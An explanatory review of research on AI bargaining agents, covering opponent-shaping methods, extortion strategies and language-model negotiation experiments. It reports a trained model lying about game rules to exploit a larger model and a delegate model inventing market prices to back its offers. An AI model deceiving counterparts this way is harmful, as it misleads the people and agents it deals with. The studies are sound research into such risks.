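A*ₜ = Aₜ + β × d × (sum of dᵗ⁻ᵏ × Aₖ over all earlier rounds k) × Bₜ

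Here t is the current round, Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in that round, Aₖ is its own advantage in an earlier round k, Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, d is the discount factor, and β sets how much weight influence gets. (In practice, Duque and colleagues divided the sum by the number of rounds instead of discounting it, which worked better.)

The second half of the formula can push in either direction, depending on two signs. The names come from Duque and colleagues:

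| Agent's past advantages, summed | Partner's advantage now | Effect on the agent's current move | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

If two agents in the proportional-claims game currently cooperate at random half of the time, each averages 4 per round. This example ignores the effect of a claim on later rounds and sets β to 1 and d to 0.9. Averaged over the partner's possible choices, cooperating has an advantage of −0.25 for the agent and 1.25 for the partner, while greed has an advantage of 0.25 for the agent and −1.25 for the partner.

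If both cooperated in the first round, each earned 5, so the agent's past advantage is 1. In the second round, the modified advantage of cooperating is

−0.25 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.76,

and that of greed is −0.76. The agent learns to cooperate after mutual cooperation. If both were greedy in the first round, each earned 3 and the past advantage is −1. The modified advantage of cooperating is then −1.26 and that of greed is 1.26, so the agent learns to answer greed with greed. An agent's payoff depends much more on its partner's claim than on its own, so the rule comes close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues' agents learned something very similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

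The partner's reward enters this formula without making the agent generous. After a bad history, the agent favours moves that hurt the partner.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero whenever the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium, so it won't disturb a good one. But it also won't push the agents towards cooperation if both are certain to claim everything in every round, which is a bad equilibrium. They therefore have to discover reciprocity before they settle into greed.

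### The negotiation experiment

Duque and colleagues tested three ways of training agents for repeated proportional claims, with goods worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. The agents saw the previous round's claims. For comparison, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, which here produces naive learners. They trained one set of PPO agents on each agent's own rewards and another on the sum of both agents' rewards. They trained each kind of agent from 10 random starting points ("seeds"), then paired the finished agents for 50 episodes of 16 rounds.

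| Training | With its own kind | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, own reward | Both claim nearly everything and earn little | Equally greedy |
| PPO, summed rewards | Both earn a lot | Keeps cooperating and loses out |
| Advantage Alignment | Both cooperate | Resists exploitation |

Like the prosocial agents that divided fruit, an agent trained on summed rewards is easy to exploit. When its partner claims everything, the total is 8 if it cooperates and 6 if it retaliates, so it cooperates and earns 2.5 a round while its partner earns 5.5. This wastes less than mutual greed, but few people would want that agent to represent them. If two people each choose between the two PPO rewards for their agents, and the agents then behave as the payoffs suggest, the people face the agents' original prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5.5, 5, 3 and 2.5.

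A reciprocating agent avoids most of this loss. Over 16 rounds against an agent that is always greedy, tit-for-tat earns 2.5 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 15, for a total of 47.5, while a greedy agent in its place would earn 48. In a sample game from the experiment, two Advantage Alignment agents opened with greedy claims and then became more cooperative, so they may have been more cautious than tit-for-tat.

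Duque and colleagues tested the agents over a fixed 16 rounds, but their settings list 50 rounds for training, so the agents had little chance to learn which round of a test would be the last. A fixed length should otherwise undermine cooperation among agents that can reason back from the end.

The result shows that training can find a robust cooperative strategy for this game, but training was unstable. Duque and colleagues therefore used the version of each agent that had earned the most during training rather than the final one. They suspect that the instability starts when an agent concentrates on the largest possible claim. The sizes of the score gaps between agents are also uncertain. An agent that always cooperates scored 0.25 against one that always claims everything, which scored 0.30, but the reward formula implies 2.67 and 4.67, a much larger ratio.

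The researchers made the values public because Advantage Alignment uses estimates of the partner's expected rewards, which would have given it an unfair edge over PPO if the values had been private. The experiment therefore leaves out bluffing and the losses that private information causes.

Putting more weight on influence doesn't always make an agent safer. In another of their experiments, seven agents harvested apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. When the weight, β, was 0.5, the agents in most runs learned to eat as fast as they could. At 1, agents guarded their own bushes and ate moderately. At 2, they left enough apples on every bush and earned the most as a group, but greedy outsiders could exploit them.

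### Influence over a partner that only adapts

An agent can also use its influence to take a larger share. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed, unequal relation between the two scores, whatever the other player does.

The proportional-claims payoffs allow a simple version. After any round in which Bill cooperates, Rose cooperates with probability one half. After any round in which he is greedy, she is greedy. If Bill cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, Rose does so in y/2 of them, and their average payoffs are

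Rose: 3 + 2.5y − 0.5(y/2) = 3 + 2.25y

Bill: 3 + 2.5(y/2) − 0.5y = 3 + 0.75y.

Whatever Bill does, Rose's gain over mutual greed is three times his. He earns more when he cooperates more often, so if he learns from his own payoffs, he ends up cooperating every time and earns 3.75 to her 5.25. The total is 9, compared with 10 from mutual cooperation and 6 from mutual greed.

Press and Dyson conclude that an adaptive player's best response is to accept the extortion. A player with theory of mind can do better because it can see that the extortioner also has something to lose. The game then becomes an ultimatum game. Bill gives up 0.75 a round by refusing to cooperate, and Rose loses 2.25. Refusing may benefit him if he expects her to change her strategy in response, but if she never does, it only reduces the total surplus further.

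When two extortioners meet, each cooperates half as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn 3. The choice between extorting and always cooperating is therefore a game of chicken, with T = 5.25, R = 5, S = 3.75 and P = 3. The Aperiodical gives an example in prison sentences, where an extortioner serves about 1.3 years per round and a compliant partner about 3.1, but two extortioners serve 4 years each.

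Extortioners also cannot easily take over a population. If everyone extorts, everyone earns 3, but a newcomer who always cooperates earns 3.75. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that strategies like Press and Dyson's are unstable under evolution. According to the paper, extortioners could gain by recognising each other, but this advantage would probably be short-lived because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

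Tit-for-tat resists extortion by answering each of Rose's greedy claims with one of its own, until both agents are making greedy claims. Rose then gains nothing from the extortion, but the total surplus falls from 9 to 6. An agent that resists exploitation therefore protects the surplus only if its partners learn to stop trying to exploit it.

One-sided influence can also help both agents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained one language model to shape another, which was a naive learner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the paper changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. Without a shaper, both agents ended up defecting and earned 1 each. With one, every run reached mutual cooperation, and the naive learner's reward rose to 2.86. But the shaper's payoffs were set to favor cooperation, and the naive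 learner never tried to shape it in return.

### When each agent expects the other to give way

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner. This is false when two LOLA agents meet, and in some games the mistake is expensive. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed an example with two people on a tandem who face opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. In terms of payoffs, the game is

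first rider: 2x − (x + y)²

second rider: 2y − (x + y)².

Each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't cancel out. Only the sum x + y affects the total payoff. If one rider pushes harder, a naive partner eases off to keep the sum near 1. A LOLA agent predicts that its partner will ease off, so it pushes harder. When both riders are LOLA agents, both push harder and neither eases off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

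Their formula for the point where two LOLA agents settle is x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), where α is the learning rate, the size of each agent's learning steps. The payoffs follow from it:

| Pair | x + y | Average payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two naive learners | 1 | 0 |
| Two LOLA agents, α = 0.1 | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Two LOLA agents, α = 0.2 | 3 | −6 |

The larger the step each agent expects from the other, the more both lose. Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping (SOS), reduces the influence term when that term would turn the agent against the direction it would otherwise take, or when neither agent has much to gain from a small change of its own. Two SOS agents averaged 0 in the tandem game, the same as naive learners, and cooperated as well as LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

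But a designer who cares only about their own agent would choose LOLA over SOS for the tandem game. Hutter paired the two methods and found that a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. An agent did better with LOLA whichever of the two methods the other agent used, yet two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents. The choice of learning method was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the choice between LOLA and naive learning in Foerster and colleagues' experiment.

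Hutter also compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken by changing the payoff for mutual greed from 10 to −30. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents with a moderate η of 3 averaged 29.8 each, almost the full 30 for mutual cooperation. In chicken, the same agents averaged about 21. Two naive learners average 20 in chicken, because one learns to go straight and the other to swerve. An agent with an η of 3 could take advantage of one with an η of 1, scoring 33 points to its opponent's 10.

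The worst outcome came from the simplified formulas originally proposed for LOLA and SOS. When η was large enough, both agents went straight, each predicting that the other would swerve. SOS was meant to prevent this "arrogance" but failed here. LOLA agents did somewhat better when they played chicken many times in a row, swerving together more often.

*COLA* (2022), which proposes a variant of LOLA, points out that LOLA's prediction is inconsistent whenever the partner is not a naive learner, and mentions an earlier hypothesis that this inconsistency causes the arrogance. But a better model of the partner may not be enough, since Foerster and colleagues' agent did no better when it correctly modelled its partner as a LOLA learner.

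### How second-order traders differ

The second-order traders in Colored Trails also influenced their partners, and two of them together had no reason to hold out. Each also wrongly modelled the other as a first-order trader, but they relied less on predictions that failed. A LOLA agent keeps predicting that its partner will concede, no matter how often the partner refuses.

Another difference is that each trader wanted its partner to help find a trade that got both to their goals, and both could get this help in the same game. On the tandem, each agent wants to push while the other eases off, so they cannot both get what they want at once.

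The same difference helps explain why LOLA works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent wants its partner to cooperate and can offer its own cooperation in return, so both attempts at influence can succeed. In chicken, each agent wants its partner to yield while it stands firm, so at most one attempt can succeed. Opponent shaping is therefore a more promising remedy for overclaiming, where agents claim goods that their partners value more, than for holding out for better terms. Duque and colleagues' negotiation game tests only overclaiming, since its rules make holding out impossible.

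## Language-model negotiators

The neural networks in Duque and colleagues' experiment learned to bargain entirely from their rewards. A language model starts with many cooperative habits from human writing and from earlier training to be helpful. An agent built on one might therefore share well without a method like Advantage Alignment.

Some researchers study language-model negotiators by prompting alone, giving a model written instructions about its role and goals without changing the model. Others train the model further by reinforcement learning. With either approach, the deal rate, the total surplus and each agent's share can move in different directions.

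### Deals that leave value behind

Prompted models often agree easily but still waste surplus. In the 160 negotiations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), language models almost always reached a deal but lost 20.5% of the available joint value. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of the deals did not include it.

The models seem to have made that mistake because they misjudged each other's preferences. Greed can't explain it, because a selfish agent that understood its partner would have agreed to the option they both preferred. When the researchers questioned the models about the finished transcripts, a model's estimate of its partner's preferences shifted with the model's own stake, even though nothing about the partner had changed.

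Models can also agree too readily. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran five-party negotiations in which each party had a fallback score if the talks failed. GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but the invalid rate was 67.8% because parties accepted less than their own fallback. A high deal rate is therefore weak evidence of good bargaining.

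### A greedy instruction

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), an early study, showed that a prompt alone can make one agent greedy enough to endanger a deal. Six copies of GPT-4 negotiated a project such as an airport. They had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals, and each party privately scored the options. After 24 turns, the party proposing the project made a final offer, which passed if it met the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party providing the budget.

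The researchers told most parties to prefer any acceptable deal to none. They told greedy parties to maximise their own score while still aiming for an agreement.

| Instructions | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |

A greedy party proposed deals that gave it a higher score, and the final deal sometimes favoured it at the others' expense. The researchers ran each version only 20 times, so chance could explain the drop from 81% to 57%, but the drop to 27% is too large for that. The rules help explain the larger drop, since the group could reach a deal without one ordinary party but not without the proposer, who also made the last offer.

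### Coaching one side or both

An agent's prompt can also change between negotiations, so the agent can improve without any change to the underlying model. In *NegotiationGym*, Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play both the buyer and the seller of a laptop. After each negotiation, a coach, also a prompted model, read the transcript and added a sentence of private advice to a player's instructions. They ran 20 negotiations in each of four conditions, with coaching for the buyer, the seller, both or neither.

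With up to 20 turns, every negotiation ended in a deal, so coaching only moved surplus between the players. With a 10-turn limit that the players did not know about, some negotiations failed in every version. Coaching only the seller raised the seller's share but left the most value unclaimed, because many negotiations failed. Coaching both players led to the fewest failures.

Mangla and colleagues suggest that two coached agents learned to close deals quickly. The coach's instructions may have helped, since after a failure the coach had to give advice on reaching a good deal faster. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coach had the same instructions when it advised only the seller. Each version was tested in 20 negotiations, so a single failure changes the deal rate by five percentage points, and small differences between versions mean little.

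Their measure overstates the surplus because it runs from the seller's lowest acceptable price to the asking price, and the buyer's budget was always at least 50 dollars below the asking price. Suppose the seller would accept 1,000 dollars, asks for 1,200, and sells for 1,050 to a buyer with a budget of 1,100. Each side gains 50 dollars, but by this measure the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus. The measure also counts every failed deal as an equal loss, although failures may be more common where the true surplus is small.

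### Three games for trained models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues asked whether models that tend to cooperate still do so after reinforcement learning. They trained pairs of agents on three games, each lasting ten rounds.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B, because the models' training data probably contains a lot of text about it.

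In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. To each agent, an item is worth either 1 or 10 points, depending on its kind, and both agents can see all the values. They always value at least one kind of item differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. The agents state their claims simultaneously, and the proportional-claims rule divides the items.

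Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one free-text message, and then both claim some of the ten coins under the same proportional rule. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so an agent can detect a lie and respond to it.

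Suppose a cooperator in Trust-and-Split tells the truth, claims every coin when it has the winning hand, and claims none when it has the losing one. Two cooperators then earn 100 points a round between them, or 50 each on average. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other payoffs, in points per round:

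| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

Each round of all three games is a prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split the temptation is small, since being greedy gives an agent 2.5 more points and its partner 25 fewer.

### Naive training makes the models greedy

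The researchers first trained each model against itself, with its own points as the reward. They adapted a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to two agents. GRPO scores an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. This is difficult in a conversation because every message leads to a different situation.

Piche and colleagues therefore ran groups of whole games from the same random seed, so that the agents had the same hands or item values in every game of a group. An agent's credit is

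its reward from that round on − the average of the same quantity in the group's other games.

If an agent earns 300, 260, 240 and 200 points in four games, and each game's credit is its score minus the average of the other three, the first game gets a credit of about 67 and the last about −67. Without the shared seed, an agent that was dealt lucky hands would seem to have played well.

The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model ended up greedy in every game, with average rewards close to the values in the P column. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above it for a while and then fell sharply back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. Training made them more competent, but they still ended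 well short of the best total.

The agents in Trust-and-Split truthfully told each other their hands, then claimed all ten coins. They knew who valued the coins more, so the loss came from overclaiming rather than private information. Cao and colleagues' selfish networks also claimed everything, regardless of the messages they exchanged.

### Exploiting a larger model

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low thinking effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large model's expense, and the gap kept growing.

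One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a sample exchange, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying. If GPT-OSS-120B gives up all ten coins because of the lie, the liar gains 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B loses 100.

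A comparable experiment against GPT-5 nano, run only once, had a similar result. Both opponents were fixed and did little reasoning. These results show that a trained agent can exploit patterns in a stronger model's bargaining, but the experiments did not test a stronger model that reasoned for longer or learned from its losses.

### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues next trained the same Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for influencing how its partner learns. They also had each agent play some of its practice games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average points per round over eight training runs, with the first agent's score listed first. The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split learned from the sum of both agents' rewards.

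| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Two Advantage Alignment agents reached 86% of the best possible total in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split. Against a greedy agent, they earned nearly as much as a second greedy agent would have. But they took advantage of partners that never retaliated.

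Suppose two people each choose between naive training and Advantage Alignment for the agents that will bargain for them in Trust-and-Split. T, R, P and S for this choice are 30.0, 41.6, 27.5 and 26.2, which makes it a stag hunt. On these averages, a selfish person should choose Advantage Alignment if there is more than about a 10% chance that the other person will. The choice was a prisoner's dilemma when the alternative to naive training was an agent trained on summed rewards.

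A new naive learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat was less effective, producing roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but no robust cooperation in the other two games.

Advantage Alignment requires the other agent's rewards during training, but not once the agent is in use. A developer that trains both sides can easily supply those rewards. But two rival companies whose agents learn from each other during real deals would have to disclose how much each deal was worth to them, and they may have good reasons not to.

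Training was also unreliable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those runs earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, so runs tended to end either near the maximum or in greedy play. All three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text under the settings used for Qwen.

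Smaller experiments with three runs each help show which parts of the method mattered. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run, even with earlier versions as practice partners. Without those partners, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to 82.7 points. Without the shared-seed comparison, agents in Trust-and-Split earned only 27.0.

### Training a better delegate

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SocialRL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to get good deals for its users. Their six tasks were two games of dividing goods, two kinds of price haggling, negotiating a job contract and scheduling a meeting.

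The rewards measure only how well the agent does for the person it represents. In price haggling, the reward is the agent's share of the range between two reference prices. The two sides' shares add up to 1 for any price within that range, and a failed deal earns nothing. In the goods and contract games, the reward compares the agent's score z, scaled from 0 to 1, with a reference score m:

reward = [s((z − m)/0.2) − s(−m/0.2)] ÷ [s((1 − m)/0.2) − s(−m/0.2)], where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

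For the division of goods, m is normally the best score the agent could get from a Pareto-efficient division in which neither side would prefer the other's goods. The reward rises most steeply around m. Although m is based on a fair division, the reward doesn't make the agent fair, because a higher score for the agent always earns a higher reward.

The curve also affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose m is 0.6, and an agent with an offer worth 0.4 could hold out for 0.6 but would get nothing if the talks failed. If its reward equaled its score, it should hold out when its chance of success is above 67%. With this curve, the threshold is 49%, so the agent has more reason to refuse a poor offer and risk losing the whole deal.

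Training raised the model's average score across the six tasks from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.1. In one haggling task, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or highest acceptable price in 62% of its opening messages, and its opening offers averaged 96% of that price. After training, the buyer stopped revealing either figure and opened at 36% of its highest acceptable price. In the other haggling task, the trained model sometimes invented market prices to support its offers.

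The effect on the deal rate varied. In one of the goods games, failures fell from 4.5% after initial imitation training to 0.5% after reinforcement learning. In scheduling, 74% of the trained agent's negotiations led to a meeting, compared with 92% for a model trained on haggling alone, though the trained agent got its best available time more than twice as often. If the two sides' preferences for meeting times are exact opposites, every meeting has the same total value, so the lower deal rate lost about a fifth of the surplus the other model achieved.

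Hua and colleagues do not report the total surplus, but for one model it can be inferred from the score. GPT-5.5, which they prompted but did not train, averaged 0.985 as the buyer in the first haggling task. A failed negotiation scores 0 and a deal scores at most 1, so GPT-5.5 must have closed at least 98.5% of its negotiations. It took almost all of the surplus and lost almost none to failed negotiations, as a tough agent can in a game of chicken when its partner yields.

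### Prompts to reason about the partner

Prompting language models to think about their partner's mind has had mixed results in bargaining so far, although second-order reasoning helped the simulated traders in Colored Trails. Few of the results distinguish between a larger total surplus and a larger share for one negotiator.

The best evidence for a larger total comes from Abdelnabi and colleagues. In their most successful prompt, they told GPT-4 to infer what the other parties wanted before it made a proposal. Without that instruction, the deal rate fell from 81% to 60%. A deal had to be acceptable to at least five parties, so the additional deals probably benefited most of the parties. But the researchers ran about 20 games per version, so the difference could be due to chance.

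Hua and colleagues used a similar prompt, which asked a small model to state what its partner wanted, choose its own move and then predict the partner's response. The model's average score on four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353, and its score on the job contract fell by more than half. When they instead trained it to imitate such reasoning by GPT-5.2, its average score rose to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on GPT-5.2's moves alone. These are the small model's own scores, so they don't show whether its partners gained or lost.

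The ability to predict the partner's next move was associated with higher scores, while the ability to identify the partner's preferences had little relation to them. The untrained model identified preferences correctly 62% of the time but predicted the next move correctly only about 54% of the time. A seller who knows that a buyer wants a blue cap still has to judge whether she will walk away if he asks for 10 dollars more.

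*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports results from ultimatum games. The players divide a fixed sum, so a prompt can increase the total only by making agreement more likely. When both agents were told to be selfless, one model accepted every offer under the plain prompt, 80% under a prompt for first-order reasoning, and 10% under either a zero-order prompt or one that combined both orders. Another model's acceptance rate fell from 90% under the plain prompt to 60% under the zero-order one, and the other models' rates changed by at most 20 percentage points. The rates come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests very few games per version.

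Part of the difficulty is that these prompts rarely specify how the agent should use what it learns about its partner. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) instructs an agent to consider how its partner's interests "align or conflict" with its own and to use this in its strategy, while its goal remains to maximise its own reward. An agent could follow that instruction by looking for either a better trade or a weakness in its partner. Another instruction in the same experiments tells the agents to share their needs at the start of each round, which informs them directly but also makes them easier to exploit.

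### Trust among several parties

Sarker and colleagues also tested whether language models use what they learn about each other. The same five parties played 20 negotiations in a row, and one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so without the saboteur's vote all four honest parties had to agree. Every negotiation had at least one deal that was better than the fallback for all four.

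After each game, the agents gave each other trust scores, which they carried into the next one. In some versions they received only the scores, and in others they also received guidance on how to use them. These are the results for Grok-4.1-Fast when one honest party was a hard bargainer, the other three were more agreeable, and the agents chose their own criteria for trust:

| What the agents had | Deal rate | Average gain of an honest party |
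|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 5.87 |
| Trust scores | 45.0% | 5.86 |
| Trust scores and guidance | 68.5% | 8.52 |
| Random scores and guidance | 55.5% | 6.87 |

Gains are measured in points above the fallback, and failed games count as zero. Trust scores and guidance together raised the honest parties' total gain by 45%, almost entirely because more games ended in a deal. The average gain per completed deal was about 12.9 points without trust scores and 12.4 with scores and guidance.

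The agents identified the saboteur accurately even without guidance, but they didn't act on this. Hard bargainers rejected most offers that were better than their fallback. One trusted the proposer but still held out for a better deal, because it was too early to assume that the others had conceded all they could. Other agents rejected good deals because they expected the saboteur to block them.

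Sabotage and pessimism, rather than greed, therefore caused some of the failures. The benefit of guidance also depended on the model. With the same method, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but its deal rate rose by at most 16 percentage points, and it showed no significant improvement when two of the honest parties were hard bargainers.

### Tournaments

A tournament can test an agent against strategies its designer did not anticipate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from many countries wrote and refined prompts for agents that negotiated with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning all mattered for performance. Warmth and dominance roughly match the two sides of the negotiator's dilemma.

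*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament of nine kinds of negotiating software and an extension to nine agents based on language models. One agent, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated two-party negotiations, closed far fewer deals when rivals on its own side of the market competed with it for scarce demand. A version trained among rivals avoided this collapse but did badly because the inputs it received in the tournament differed from those in its training. An agent that does well against a single partner can therefore do badly in a market.

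### How far the results carry

Most of these games are much simpler than real negotiations. Piche and colleagues' two splitting games always end in a division, so they test overclaiming but not deadlock. In NegotiationGym the agents bargain only over a price, so they can't create value by trading one issue for another. *PieArena* (2026) is a benchmark of more realistic cases from business-school teaching, where agents also have to reason about their partner's alternatives. But these cases make it harder to tell whether a deal failed because of greed, misunderstanding or a lack of mutual benefit.

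The models are a more serious limitation. The training experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the early prompting studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have surpassed. A stronger model might discover reciprocity by itself. But in a single round, claiming everything is the dominant strategy no matter how capable the agent is, and naive training doesn't reward an agent for changing what its partner learns. The result for naive training is therefore more likely to carry over to larger models than the exact scores or the success of a particular prompt.

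Models may also recognise a textbook game and repeat what they have read about it. Removing the name of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully prevent this, because its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are famous. Familiarity could explain why the models started out cooperative in that game, but it explains less well why training made them greedy, since they also became greedy in Trust-and-Split, which was new. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their game from a well-known teaching exercise and tested the effect of familiar wording by renaming the parties and issues. GPT-4 reached a deal in 86% of the renamed games and 81% of the originals.
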